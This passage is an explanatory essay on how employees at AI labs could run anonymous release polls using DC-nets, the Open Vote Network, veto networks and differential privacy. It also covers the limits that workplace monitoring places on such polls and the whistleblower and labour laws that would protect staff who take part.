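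That settles which masks B used, but not which answer B added to them. Call B's output *O*. If B said no, *O* equals the combined mask, so dividing the combined commitment by *g*^*O* removes the mask and leaves a power of *h* whose exponent B knows. If B said yes, dividing by *g*^(*O* − 1) does the same. An either/or proof that B knows one of these two exponents therefore shows that the answer is 0 or 1. Franck and van de Graaf use such proofs to stop people from jamming messages, and mention voting as a possible application.

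This arrangement suits lab staff because nobody can read their answers, even by breaking the mathematics ten years later. Somebody who could break it during the poll might still forge a proof and corrupt the count.

The method takes more effort than using a pack of cards. The masks have to be very large random numbers, so pairs would need to exchange them on memory sticks, and everyone would need trustworthy software. Franck and van de Graaf regard secure agreement on the masks as the main remaining practical problem. Participants can also no longer lie about their masks under pressure, because a false value wouldn't fit the commitment.

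### The Open Vote Network

*Anonymous voting by two-round public discussion* (Hao, Ryan and Zieliński, 2010) describes a protocol designed specifically for counting votes, now known as the Open Vote Network. It needs no meetings, private messages or servers that hold secrets. Each participant posts two messages on a board that everyone can read, and anyone can then compute the count.

They first agree on an order and on a public number *g*, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The protocol then has two rounds:

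1. Each participant picks a secret number and publishes *g* to the power of that number as a public key, with a proof of knowing the secret. Everybody then computes a combined key for each participant by multiplying the public keys of all earlier participants and dividing by those of all later ones.
2. Each participant raises their combined key to the power of their own secret, multiplies the result by *g* if the answer is yes, and publishes it with a proof that the answer is 0 or 1.

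If the four participants' secrets are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, their combined keys are *g* to the powers −*b* − *c* − *d*, *a* − *c* − *d*, *a* + *b* − *d* and *a* + *b* + *c*. Multiplying the four round-2 messages adds up their exponents, so apart from the answers the exponent is

*a*(−*b* − *c* − *d*) + *b*(*a* − *c* − *d*) + *c*(*a* + *b* − *d*) + *d*(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 0.

Every product of two secrets, such as *ab*, is a mask that appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The Open Vote Network is an additive DC-net in the exponents, with a complete key graph that the participants don't have to set up pair by pair.

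Here is the same poll with *g* = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, which is far too small to be secure:

| Participant | Answer | Secret | Public key (round 1) | Combined key | Message (round 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 13 |

The four messages multiply to 12 × 2 × 18 × 13 = 5,616, which is 4 modulo 23. Since 4 is 2^2, two people said yes. Finding an unknown exponent is normally hopeless with numbers of realistic size, but with sixteen people the count must be between 0 and 16, so a computer can try the seventeen possible powers of *g* until one matches.

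If B entered −1, everyone would see B's proof fail in round 2. As in any complete graph, all the other participants would have to collude to isolate one person's answer. In *How to vote anonymously under ubiquitous surveillance*, Hao thinks it unlikely that anyone will find a significantly more efficient decentralised scheme with the same security.

McCorry and colleagues implemented the protocol on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose computers all run the same program and so enforce the rules without a central server. They tested it with forty simulated voters. Creating the 0-or-1 proof took about half a second on a laptop, casting and checking a vote took slightly longer, and the final tally took about an eighth of a second. The election would have cost about $32 at November 2016 prices. Ethereum's limits on computation capped the electorate at about sixty people, so this version could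 serve one team but not a whole lab.

Sixteen colleagues need only a page that shows all of them the same messages, not a blockchain. A blockchain would also keep a permanent public copy of answers whose secrecy is only computational, which most of them wouldn't want. McCorry and colleagues point out another weakness, unrelated to Ethereum. Voters who keep their secret number can use it to prove how they voted, so somebody with power over them can demand the proof. The researchers therefore recommend the system only for elections in which coercion is unlikely.

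The Open Vote Network also has the older problems of DC-nets. If anyone who published a key in round 1 disappears before round 2, the keys don't cancel and nobody gets a count. The last person to publish in round 2 can calculate the total before doing so. Khader and colleagues proposed their recovery round for this protocol and also added a round in which everyone commits to a vote. A careful poll therefore takes at least three rounds.

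### Asking only whether anyone objects

The Open Vote Network grew out of the anonymous veto network, which Hao and Zieliński first presented in 2006 and describe in *The Power of Anonymous Veto in Public Discussion* (2009). The two protocols have the same first round. In the second, participants who don't object raise their combined key to the power of their own secret, as before. Those who object use a new random number as the exponent instead. If nobody objects, the exponents cancel and the messages multiply to 1. Otherwise, the product is almost certain to be some other, meaningless number.

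One objection and fifteen therefore look the same. This is less informative than a count, but more useful than Chaum's original protocol, in which two objections cancel out. Cheating is also harder. To cancel A's objection, B would have to publish the number that brings the product back to 1 and prove knowledge of the exponent behind it. If everyone else has already published, B can compute the number but not the exponent. B can easily fake an objection, but this achieves nothing that a normal objection wouldn't.

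*PriVeto* (Bag, Azad and Hao) describes two remaining weaknesses. Somebody who objected can recompute the result as if they hadn't, and so learn whether anyone else objected. The last person to publish can see the outcome before deciding whether to object. PriVeto prevents both by binding participants to their answers in the first round, before anyone can compute the result, and still needs only two rounds.

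Ding, Emery and colleagues warn that the anonymity of all earlier veto networks depends on a mathematical assumption that large quantum computers could break, and they propose two post-quantum replacements. The Open Vote Network depends on the same assumption.

A veto would suit the sixteen only if the decision depended on whether anyone objected. Whether one objection should stop a release is a separate question. A veto would hide the number of objectors, which would keep a lone objector from looking isolated but would also conceal the support for an objection raised by five people.

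### Insincere answers

A 0-or-1 proof limits each participant to adding at most one to the count, but it can't show whether they answered sincerely. Three of the sixteen researchers might privately want to delay the release but say no because their shares will be worth more if it goes ahead. Another might say yes because a delay would free up computers for a different project. All four would pass every check, as would someone who had misread the question.

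## What can the count itself give away?

Even if every mask stays secret and every answer is valid, the poll still publishes its total. A secure protocol hides everything except the result, but Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2011) point out in *Distributed Private Data Analysis* that this doesn't help if people can work out somebody's answer from the result.

A total of 0 or 16 would reveal how all sixteen researchers answered. If the total is 1, the sole objector learns that nobody else objected. Similarly, when Anthropic published that one person out of eighteen had said Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, that person could tell that none of the other seventeen had said so.

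A total of 5 is less revealing, because an outsider would suspect each of the sixteen equally, at 31%.

Unanimity is much more likely in small groups. If each person independently has a 90% chance of saying no, five people all say no 59% of the time, sixteen people 19% of the time, and a hundred people almost never. A unanimous no probably does little harm, since it exposes only people who agreed with the release. If fifteen of the sixteen said yes, each person would be 94% likely to have said yes, but a lab can hardly punish fifteen researchers. Low totals are more of a problem, because management might think it worth finding out who the few objectors were.

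### When a manager already suspects someone

Suppose that before the poll a manager thinks one outspoken researcher is 80% likely to say yes and each of the other fifteen is 20% likely to. The manager then sees a total of 5 yes answers.

If the outspoken researcher said yes, four of the others did too, which had a probability of 18.8%. If the outspoken researcher said no, five of the others said yes, which had a probability of 10.3%. The total is therefore 1.82 times as likely if the manager's suspicion is right, so the manager's odds of 4 to 1 rise to 7.3 to 1, a probability of 88%.

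The manager expected about four yes answers and got five, so everyone looks a little more likely to have answered yes. For each of the other fifteen, the probability rises from 20% to 27%. A total of 1 would have lowered the outspoken researcher's probability to 52%, and a total of 0 would have shown that the researcher answered no.

### Two totals are worse than one

The comparison that can expose a dropout also works on polls taken months apart. If one of the sixteen leaves the company and the count falls from five of sixteen to four of fifteen, that person had said yes, unless someone else changed their answer. The same subtraction works when someone joins, or when three people leave together and the count drops by three.

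The comparison still leaks information when people change their minds between the polls, though less. If each of the remaining fifteen had a 5% chance of switching, the probability that the leaver had said yes would be about 65%, up from 31%.

Breakdowns have the same effect within a single poll. The five yes answers might come from these teams:

| Team | People | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 4 | 4 |
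| Pretraining | 7 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 0 |

Anyone who sees this table knows how nine of the sixteen people answered. Leaving out the alignment team's result wouldn't hide it, because readers could subtract the other two teams' results from the total of five. Splitting the answers by seniority as well would make the groups even smaller.

Public elections have this problem too, since many American states publish results for small areas and the names of people who voted. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, measured it for the 2.1 million people who voted in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020. If officials had published results only by precinct, unanimous totals would have revealed at least one choice made by each of 19 voters. Splitting each precinct by method of voting, as the county does, raises that number to 1,088, and publishing every ballot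 separately would raise it to 3,492. Nearly half of those 3,492 had cast provisional ballots, which election officials give to voters whose registration is in doubt. Provisional ballots made up only 0.3% of the total, but they formed tiny groups, as two-person teams at a lab would.

Someone who gets enough counts for overlapping, randomly chosen subsets of a group can reconstruct most of the individual answers, even if every count is slightly wrong. *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* (Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008) cites this result by Dinur and Nissim.

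### Publishing less

Election officials often refuse to publish totals for small groups. Kuriwaki and colleagues found minimums of five, ten or thirty votes in American states, while Germany merges any precinct with fewer than fifty votes into another. In Maricopa, withholding details for groups of five or fewer would have prevented 65% of the exposures. Preventing all of them would have required a minimum above thirty and hidden details about more than 11,000 ballots that were never at risk.

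For sixteen researchers, a minimum group size of ten rules out nearly every breakdown of the count, and a minimum of thirty rules out the poll itself. Neither minimum prevents someone from comparing polls taken before and after a departure, so the group also needs a rule against repeating a question when the roster has changed by only one or two people.

A DC-net can enforce a ban on breaking the count down by team. If every pair in the group shares a mask, nobody can work out a team's subtotal from the published outputs, because the masks its members share with other teams don't cancel. Election officials can see small totals before they decide to withhold them. In a DC-net nobody sees them, except that colluders can subtract their own answers from the total to get the subtotal for everyone else. But management loses useful information, because a single total can't show whether yes answers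 came from most areas of the company's work, as Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 was supposed to do.

The group could also publish only whether the count reached some threshold, such as five. This hides the difference between five objectors and sixteen, but it may not protect a suspect. If the manager in the earlier example learns only that at least five people said yes, the probability that the outspoken researcher was one of them rises to 90%. That is slightly higher than after an exact count of five, because the true number might be larger. Comparing two results can also still reveal someone's answer. If one person leaves and the result changes from "reached" to "not reached", that person said yes, again assuming nobody else switched.

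A threshold also requires more than the additive DC-net, in which anyone who adds up the outputs sees the exact count. Hiding the count requires either a tool that holds reports back until enough of them match or a more general kind of secure computation, which Beimel and colleagues note exists for any function a computer can feasibly evaluate.

### Differential privacy

Any of these exact rules can fail if an observer already knows enough about the other participants. Differential privacy avoids this by adding random noise to the result, which limits how much any one person's answer can affect the probability of each possible result.

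Take any two sets of answers, *x* and *x*′, that differ in only one person's answer. A method *M* of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *V*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) in *V*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) in *V*].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. If it is 0, the answers have no effect on the result, so the result is perfectly private but useless. If it is 1, changing one person's answer can make a result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. An exact count fails the test for every ε, because if one of the five objectors had said no, the chance of publishing a 5 would have dropped from certainty to zero.

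For a count, the usual noise is a whole number from the *two-sided geometric distribution*. The probability of adding *z* to the count is

(1 − α)/(1 + α) × α^|*z*|, where α = e^−ε.

With ε = 1, a true count of 5 is reported as 5 about 46% of the time, as 4 or 6 about 34% of the time, and as 3 or 7 about 12% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases, the reported count is off by more than 2. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.4 people.

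This satisfies the definition because one person's answer changes the true count by at most one, and the probabilities of neighbouring noise values differ by exactly the permitted factor. For example, the chance of publishing a 5 is 46% if the true count is 5 and 17% if it is 4, a ratio of 2.72. Ghosh and colleagues proved that no other method does better for a single count at the same ε. This is true whatever readers believed beforehand and however much they mind large errors compared with small ones, as long as they interpret the published number sensibly, for example by reading −1 as 0.

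Suppose the manager knows how fifteen of the researchers answered and thinks the sixteenth is as likely to have said yes as no. An exact total would reveal the sixteenth answer. With ε = 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most 2.72, so the manager can't become more than 73% sure. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis on differential privacy, gives a similar example in which a 50% suspicion can rise to at most 75%, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

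A manager who starts at 80% could end up between 60% and 92%. That range includes the 88% from the exact count, so noise makes little difference in an ordinary case like that one. It matters in extreme cases, such as a unanimous result, a manager who knows nearly everyone's answer, or a comparison of polls before and after somebody leaves. The leaver's answer affected only the first total, so with noise added, the manager can't work it out by subtracting the second.

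The limit covers only what a person's own answer reveals, and the manager might infer more about that person from other people's answers. If the manager believes that the four alignment researchers always agree, the total can change the odds on each of them by more than a factor of 2.72, because it reflects all four answers.

Repeating a poll also weakens the protection that noise provides. If the same question is polled ten times with fresh noise, the average of the ten counts is typically off by only about 0.4 people. The privacy parameters add up to 10, which means the published counts could be up to about 22,000 times as likely under one answer from a participant as under the other. The participants should decide in advance how many noisy counts they will publish.

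### Randomised response

Participants can also add the noise themselves before they reveal anything. In *randomised response*, which dates from 1965, each person answers truthfully with a fixed probability and gives the opposite answer otherwise. For example, each researcher could toss two coins in private and reverse their answer if both landed heads, which gives a truthful answer with probability 3/4. They could then raise their hands in front of management, since a raised hand proves little.

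A person who means yes raises a hand with probability 3/4, and one who means no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, according to lecture notes from Boston University.

If *k* of *n* people raise their hands, the estimate of the true count is 2*k* − *n*/2. When five of the sixteen mean yes, an average of 5 × 3/4 + 11 × 1/4 = 6.5 hands go up, and 2 × 6.5 − 8 = 5. But the number of hands varies with the coins, and doubling it doubles the error. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 people, compared with 1.2 for geometric noise on the total at the same ε. Even if nobody wanted a delay, the estimate would be six or more 8% of the time.

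The error arises because each person adds enough noise to hide their own answer without help. It grows with the square root of the group's size, whereas the error from adding noise only to the total stays the same. Beimel and colleagues proved that no scheme can do substantially better in a large group if participants only send disguised answers to a collector, in one round or a few.

The great advantage of randomised response is that each person's protection depends only on their own coin tosses. Even if fifteen colleagues pooled what they knew, they still would not know what the sixteenth really thinks. This does not by itself show that people answer more honestly.

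### Sharing out the noise in a DC-net

A DC-net can provide the smaller error of a noisy total without a trusted organiser. Each participant adds a small random number to their answer before applying the masks. The masks cancel as usual, leaving the count plus everyone's noise, so nobody sees the exact count. *Improving Utility of Differentially Private Mechanisms through Cryptography-based Technologies* (2020) explains that the noise has to come from many people because anyone who knew all of it could subtract it.

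The shares have to add up to two-sided geometric noise, which is the difference between two ordinary geometric numbers. Participants can draw their shares using the negative binomial distribution, according to *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2024). Each geometric number can be the sum of sixteen independent negative binomial numbers, so each researcher draws two of these, subtracts one from the other, and adds the result to their answer.

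With ε = 1, about 94% of the researchers would add 0. On average, slightly less than one of the sixteen adds a nonzero number, but nobody knows who. If one person draws 1 and another −2, a true count of 5 comes out as 4. The modulus should be fairly large, perhaps 100, so that everyone can recognise a 99 as −1.

*Private Stream Aggregation Revisited* (2015) compares a similar scheme, in which usually only one user adds noise, with schemes in which every user adds a little. *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (2024) notes that masked sums can be as accurate as sums with noise added by a trusted organiser, if each of *n* users contributes about 1/*n* of the noise variance.

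Colluders know their own shares of the noise and can subtract them from the published total. If eight of the sixteen participants pool theirs, the standard deviation of the remaining noise falls from 1.4 to just under 1. The effective ε for the other eight is then about 1.7, so the odds on someone's answer could change by a factor of 5.3. To prevent this, each participant can draw a larger share, so that any eight shares supply all the noise the group needs. The noise in the published total then has a standard deviation of about 1.9.

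Dropouts also weaken the noise, because their shares never arrive. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests that everyone add enough noise for the smallest group that could finish the calculation. *PrivAgE* (2023), a system for collecting data from personal devices, scales each share by 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest fraction of users who might drop out. If the poll can finish with thirteen of the sixteen researchers, they should draw shares as if the group had thirteen members. When all sixteen take part, this raises the noise's standard deviation only from 1.4 to 1.5.

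*Dordis* (2022), a system for training models on many devices, treats dropouts as a bigger problem than colluders and assumes there will be far more of them. Among sixteen colleagues who have agreed to take part, colluders are probably the bigger problem and more numerous than dropouts.

Noise also makes cheating easier. Participants can no longer catch a researcher who enters −2 by requiring a proof that the hidden number is 0 or 1, because an honest participant might add −2 as noise. Fu and Wang describe protocols in which the participants generate the noise jointly, so that nobody can choose their own share, but these require much more computation. The computing time might be acceptable for a poll, which needs only one noisy number, but the software would still be far harder to check than a pack of cards.

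A rougher method uses ordinary coins. Each of the sixteen participants tosses a coin in private and adds 1 to their answer if it lands heads. The group then subtracts 8 from the total. The noise has a standard deviation of 2. Participants can prove separately that the answer and the coin are each 0 or 1, so a cheat who chooses the coin instead of tossing it shifts the expected total by only half a person. The modulus has to be at least 33, because the sum can now reach 32. This method satisfies the definition with ε = 1 only approximately, because about one time in twenty the number of heads is so far from 8 that the odds on somebody's answer could change by a factor of more than 2.72.

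### How large does the group have to be?

If about 31% of a group wants a delay, the published figure would nearly always fall within these ranges:

| People | True count | Noisy total (ε = 1) | Randomised response (ε ≈ 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 12 |
| 100 | 31 | 28 to 34 | 14 to 48 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 307 to 313 | 256 to 364 |

The noisy totals fall within their ranges about 97% of the time, and the randomised-response estimates about 95% of the time. As the group grows, the standard deviation of randomised response rises from 3.5 people to 8.7 and then 27, but it falls as a share of the group.

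Randomised response is close to useless for sixteen people. A noisy total can distinguish a handful of objectors from a large majority, but it can't reliably show whether anyone objected. A single objection comes out as 0 or less 27% of the time. If the lab had promised to review any release with at least four objections, four real objections would also fail to trigger the review 27% of the time.

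Kuriwaki and colleagues criticise adding noise to election results for much the same reason. North Carolina adds undisclosed random numbers to some of its published results, and the state's election board has to warn that the apparent winner may not be the certified one. In most staff polls, a single vote doesn't decide anything, so some error is acceptable, but readers can't interpret a noisy count properly unless they know how much noise it contains.

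Sixteen researchers should therefore probably publish the exact count, without breaking it down or repeating the count soon after. Adding noise makes sense mainly if they think management already knows how most of the group will answer.

With a hundred people, noise of one or two hardly affects the conclusion, so there is little reason to leave it out. Randomised response still can't distinguish a seventh of the group from nearly half at that size. With a thousand people, even randomised response is accurate to within about five percentage points, which is enough for most purposes, and it requires no masks.

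Large groups can also publish some breakdowns by team. If a thousand people belong to ten teams of a hundred, each team can publish its own noisy total at ε = 1. Each person's answer affects only one of those totals, so ε is still 1 for all ten together. A team of six would still gain nothing, because noise has a bigger effect on small groups, as NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warns.

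## Could staff use it safely inside a company?

A mask protects an answer only after the participant combines the two. If A types the answer, a plain 0 or 1, into a laptop that records keystrokes, the employer can read it. Typing in the masks is just as risky, because anyone who has them can subtract them from A's published output to recover the answer.

A can't prevent this just by being careful. Two people hold each mask, so if A's fifteen colleagues all keep their copies on monitored laptops, the employer can work out A's answer as easily as if all fifteen had handed over their copies.

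### Monitoring at AI labs

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers that recorded keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and some screenshots. The software ran on a set list of work apps and websites, according to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta said it would use the data only to train AI agents to use computers.

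Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees couldn't opt out at first and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which would have been long enough to answer a poll. Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a security notice about 45,000 exposed tables, which included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme restarted.

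Answers to a poll taken on one of those laptops could have ended up in the data, where far more people than Meta intended could have read them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta wanted to learn its employees' opinions.

A personal computer isn't always safer than a company one. In July 2025, xAI told the tutors who train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, a monitoring program, and to use their own laptops if they didn't have company ones, according to a Business Insider investigation reported by People Matters. xAI later let tutors who had requested a company laptop wait for it instead of using their own, according to dev.ua. The company said it would track only the websites and apps tutors used during working hours, though Hubstaff can also track mouse movements and keystrokes.

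These cases don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind record on their researchers' machines, but research on workplaces in general gives a further reason for caution. Fortune (2026) reports that a team from three American universities signed up as an employer and tested nine widely used monitoring programs. The team found that some of the most common ones passed workers' names and email addresses to outside data brokers and technology companies.

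### Tracing leaks

OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system suggests which files or channels contained the leaked information and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

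The whole account comes from one anonymous source. Palazzolo's *Source* first reported it in the technology publication The Information in February 2026. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, treats the tool as an established fact, but AIWI's entry on the case lists the same single source.

The report is plausible, since security teams routinely check who opened or copied a file. xAI said in a lawsuit against a former researcher that it discovered the alleged theft of trade secrets during a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

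A tool like OpenAI's could find the Slack message proposing the poll and the calendar invitation for the meeting, even though it couldn't uncover individual answers. If the press then reported the count, the security team would have sixteen suspects for the leak, including the eleven people who had answered no.

### Who took part, and who refused

The protocol hides people's answers, but everyone can see who took part, who refused and usually who organised the poll.

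If a poll is voluntary, taking part can reveal something about a person's views. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried about a release. If 60% of the worried researchers join the poll and only 10% of the others do, the poll has 18 participants who are worried and 7 who aren't. Management can't read anyone's answer, but each participant is 72% likely to be worried, up from 30%. For those who stayed away, the figure falls to 16%.

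If everyone must join a poll, taking part reveals nothing about whether a researcher is worried, and the chance that any one of them is worried stays at 30%. Only management can make a poll compulsory, perhaps by adding it to the steps required before every release. Staff who run their own poll could come close to full participation by inviting whole teams and persuading nearly everybody to join, including people known to favour the release.

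Some people won't want to answer, and a late refusal would spoil the count in an ordinary DC-net. The group can give them another option by running a third count, for "no opinion", alongside the counts for yes and no. Colleagues then learn how many people chose "no opinion", but not who they were.

The organiser is harder to protect, because management will probably assume that whoever proposes the poll is worried. Several people from different teams could send the invitation together, or staff could ask the lab to adopt the poll as a regular procedure before any controversial release is due.

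### Numbers and comments

A total of five has no wording that anyone could compare with the researchers' other writing. The masked outputs also give nothing to compare, because each is equally likely to be any number in the range.

Written comments are much riskier. People differ in their punctuation, spelling and how often they use common words, and software can compare these habits with texts by known authors. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried this on blogs by 100,000 people, and their software picked the right author about a fifth of the time. A lab would have to choose among only sixteen people, and it may have years of their messages and documents.

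Asking a language model to rewrite the comment would disguise the style, but researchers should not use their employer's model, because the company may keep the original prompt. The exposed data at Meta included full prompts. Rewriting also keeps the comment's content, so a comment about a failed test may still identify the one person who ran it. The group could instead offer a short list of reasons, such as "the tests are unfinished" or "the safeguards are too weak", and count how many people choose each one. Even these totals can be revealing if only one or two people choose a reason.

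### Setting up the poll

A DC-net makes it fairly easy to check that participants work at the lab. In an ordinary anonymous web survey, the organiser has to give each employee a login or code and then avoid linking it to the employee's answer. In a DC-net, participants can show their staff badges and sign their masked outputs with their own names, because the masks hide their answers. If they can't meet, two colleagues who know a participant could confirm the person's identity and key over a video call. Sending codes to work email addresses would also establish employment, but would leave the company with a list of participants.

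The group should define the roster by a rule, such as "all technical staff on these three teams on 1 November", before anyone knows who wants to join. Otherwise an organiser could choose people likely to give a particular answer. The rule should also say whether managers are included, and participants should check the final list for people who don't exist. Anyone who declines at this stage leaves the roster, so the published result needs to state how many people the group invited as well as how many answered.

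Sixteen people can do the basic additive count without software. Each adds and subtracts fifteen numbers, which takes a few minutes with a pencil, and anyone can check the final total. Proving that every answer is 0 or 1 requires a program. Participants should be able to read its code, or ask someone they trust to read it, and check that the version on their device matches that code. Getting the same total from two independently written programs would offer some reassurance against honest mistakes, but neither program would protect an answer typed into a monitored machine.

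Staff who use computers or phones should use their own, with no work accounts or company management software on them. They should also avoid the office network, because its logs might record who visited the poll's website even if encryption hid the answers. Paper avoids most of these problems, provided nobody takes a photo of it that uploads to a work account.

The mask exchange should happen outside the office, because a surveillance camera there could film numbered cards on a table. In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The charging document includes a surveillance camera picture of the engineer in a conference room. Participants who exchange masks on memory sticks should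 keep them away from work laptops, where security software may record the copying and wrongly flag it as theft.

Researchers in different cities could exchange masks through an encrypted messaging app on their personal phones, after comparing security codes by voice to check that nobody is intercepting the messages. The poll's secrecy would then depend on the app's encryption being too hard to break. For a poll with serious consequences, it might be worth waiting to exchange masks in person at a conference or company gathering.

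### California's anonymous channel

If these precautions fail, a researcher may have to rely on the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to tell the company about dangers. A developer counts as large if it has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff from the same month, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers subject to Californian and EU rules, but doesn't specify there which of them count as large in California.

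The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also show reports and its responses to officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. The company doesn't have to meet the 2024 open letter's request that staff be able to verify that the process is anonymous.

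Answering yes to "Should this release be delayed?" probably isn't a report under this law. An employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. An employee might want a delay for a less serious reason, such as unfinished tests.

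The group could base its question on the legal standard: "Do you believe that releasing this model would create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk?" One participant could then submit the count through the channel with an explanation. This might give directors evidence that several people share a concern, but the company couldn't tell from the number alone what danger to investigate. A quarterly report to directors could also arrive after the model's release.

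SB 53's protection for reports about catastrophic risks applies only to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but considers the boundary unclear. Contractors don't qualify. Covered employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Ordinary colleagues and journalists aren't on the list, so sharing a count with the other fifteen participants may not be a protected disclosure, even if sending it to a manager is.

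LawAI also notes that staff need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need "reasonable cause" for their belief to be protected from retaliation. A researcher who used the channel on an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under that section if the company identified and punished them.

Staff would have stronger legal protection if the poll asked about compliance. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who have reasonable cause to suspect a legal violation and report it to a manager or public authority. The poll could ask, "Has the company followed its published safety framework for this release?" To be protected, researchers who answered no would still need grounds for their belief and would have to report it to one of those recipients. Many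 of the sixteen might not know enough to answer.

Anonymity can make these protections harder to use. Under SB 53, a fired researcher has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for other reasons. But a researcher who has destroyed their masks can't prove that they answered yes. Section 1102.5 is more helpful because it also covers employees whose employer *believes* they reported a violation. Staff who want to rely on the law may do better to make a separate, documented report, preferably after talking to a lawyer.

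### Other whistleblower laws

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would fit a release poll better. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law and fewer than fifty lives are at stake. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that employees could report such dangers to the government or inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. Very speculative fears would probably not qualify. The bill might therefore protect a participant who reported the count with a concrete explanation, but protection for a bare yes would be doubtful. In late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* judged new federal protections unlikely to pass soon.

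Existing federal laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. They could apply if a lab had misled investors about a model's safety, but not merely because staff wanted more time before a release.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including those who report anonymously and are later identified. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee could therefore report that a lab had skipped an assessment, but the directive wouldn't protect someone who only said they preferred a later release date.

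British law matters too, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, so a safety poll could support such a disclosure, but it would still need an explanation of the danger.

### When employees act together

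The US National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Sixteen researchers running their own poll are clearly acting together, but a delay to protect the public may have little to do with their working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, denied protection to two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The board reasoned that they had acted for the residents, not for themselves and their colleagues.

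The wording of the question could again matter. "Have you had enough time to test this model?" concerns workload as well as safety, and "Could you object to this release without harming your career?" is about how the company treats its staff. A petition by Meta employees against keystroke tracking was even more clearly about working conditions. The act excludes supervisors and managers who shape company policy, so some senior researchers might have no protection even if the question qualified.

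### Publishing the result

Giving the count to management is the safest option legally. Releasing it to the public could breach the researchers' confidentiality agreements. "Five of sixteen researchers want to delay the release of this model" might reveal that the model exists, that its release is near and that staff disagree about it. The number itself is unlikely to be a trade secret, but these agreements can cover much more than trade secrets. Asking a general question that doesn't mention an unreleased model would reduce this risk.

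SB 53 prevents covered developers from using contracts to stop the disclosures it protects, and the Senate bill would do the same for the disclosures it covers. Neither gives employees a general right to publish internal information. A 2016 federal law lets people who are reporting a suspected violation of the law disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but not to the press. The EU directive protects public disclosures in limited cases, such as when a breach creates an imminent danger to the public or when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

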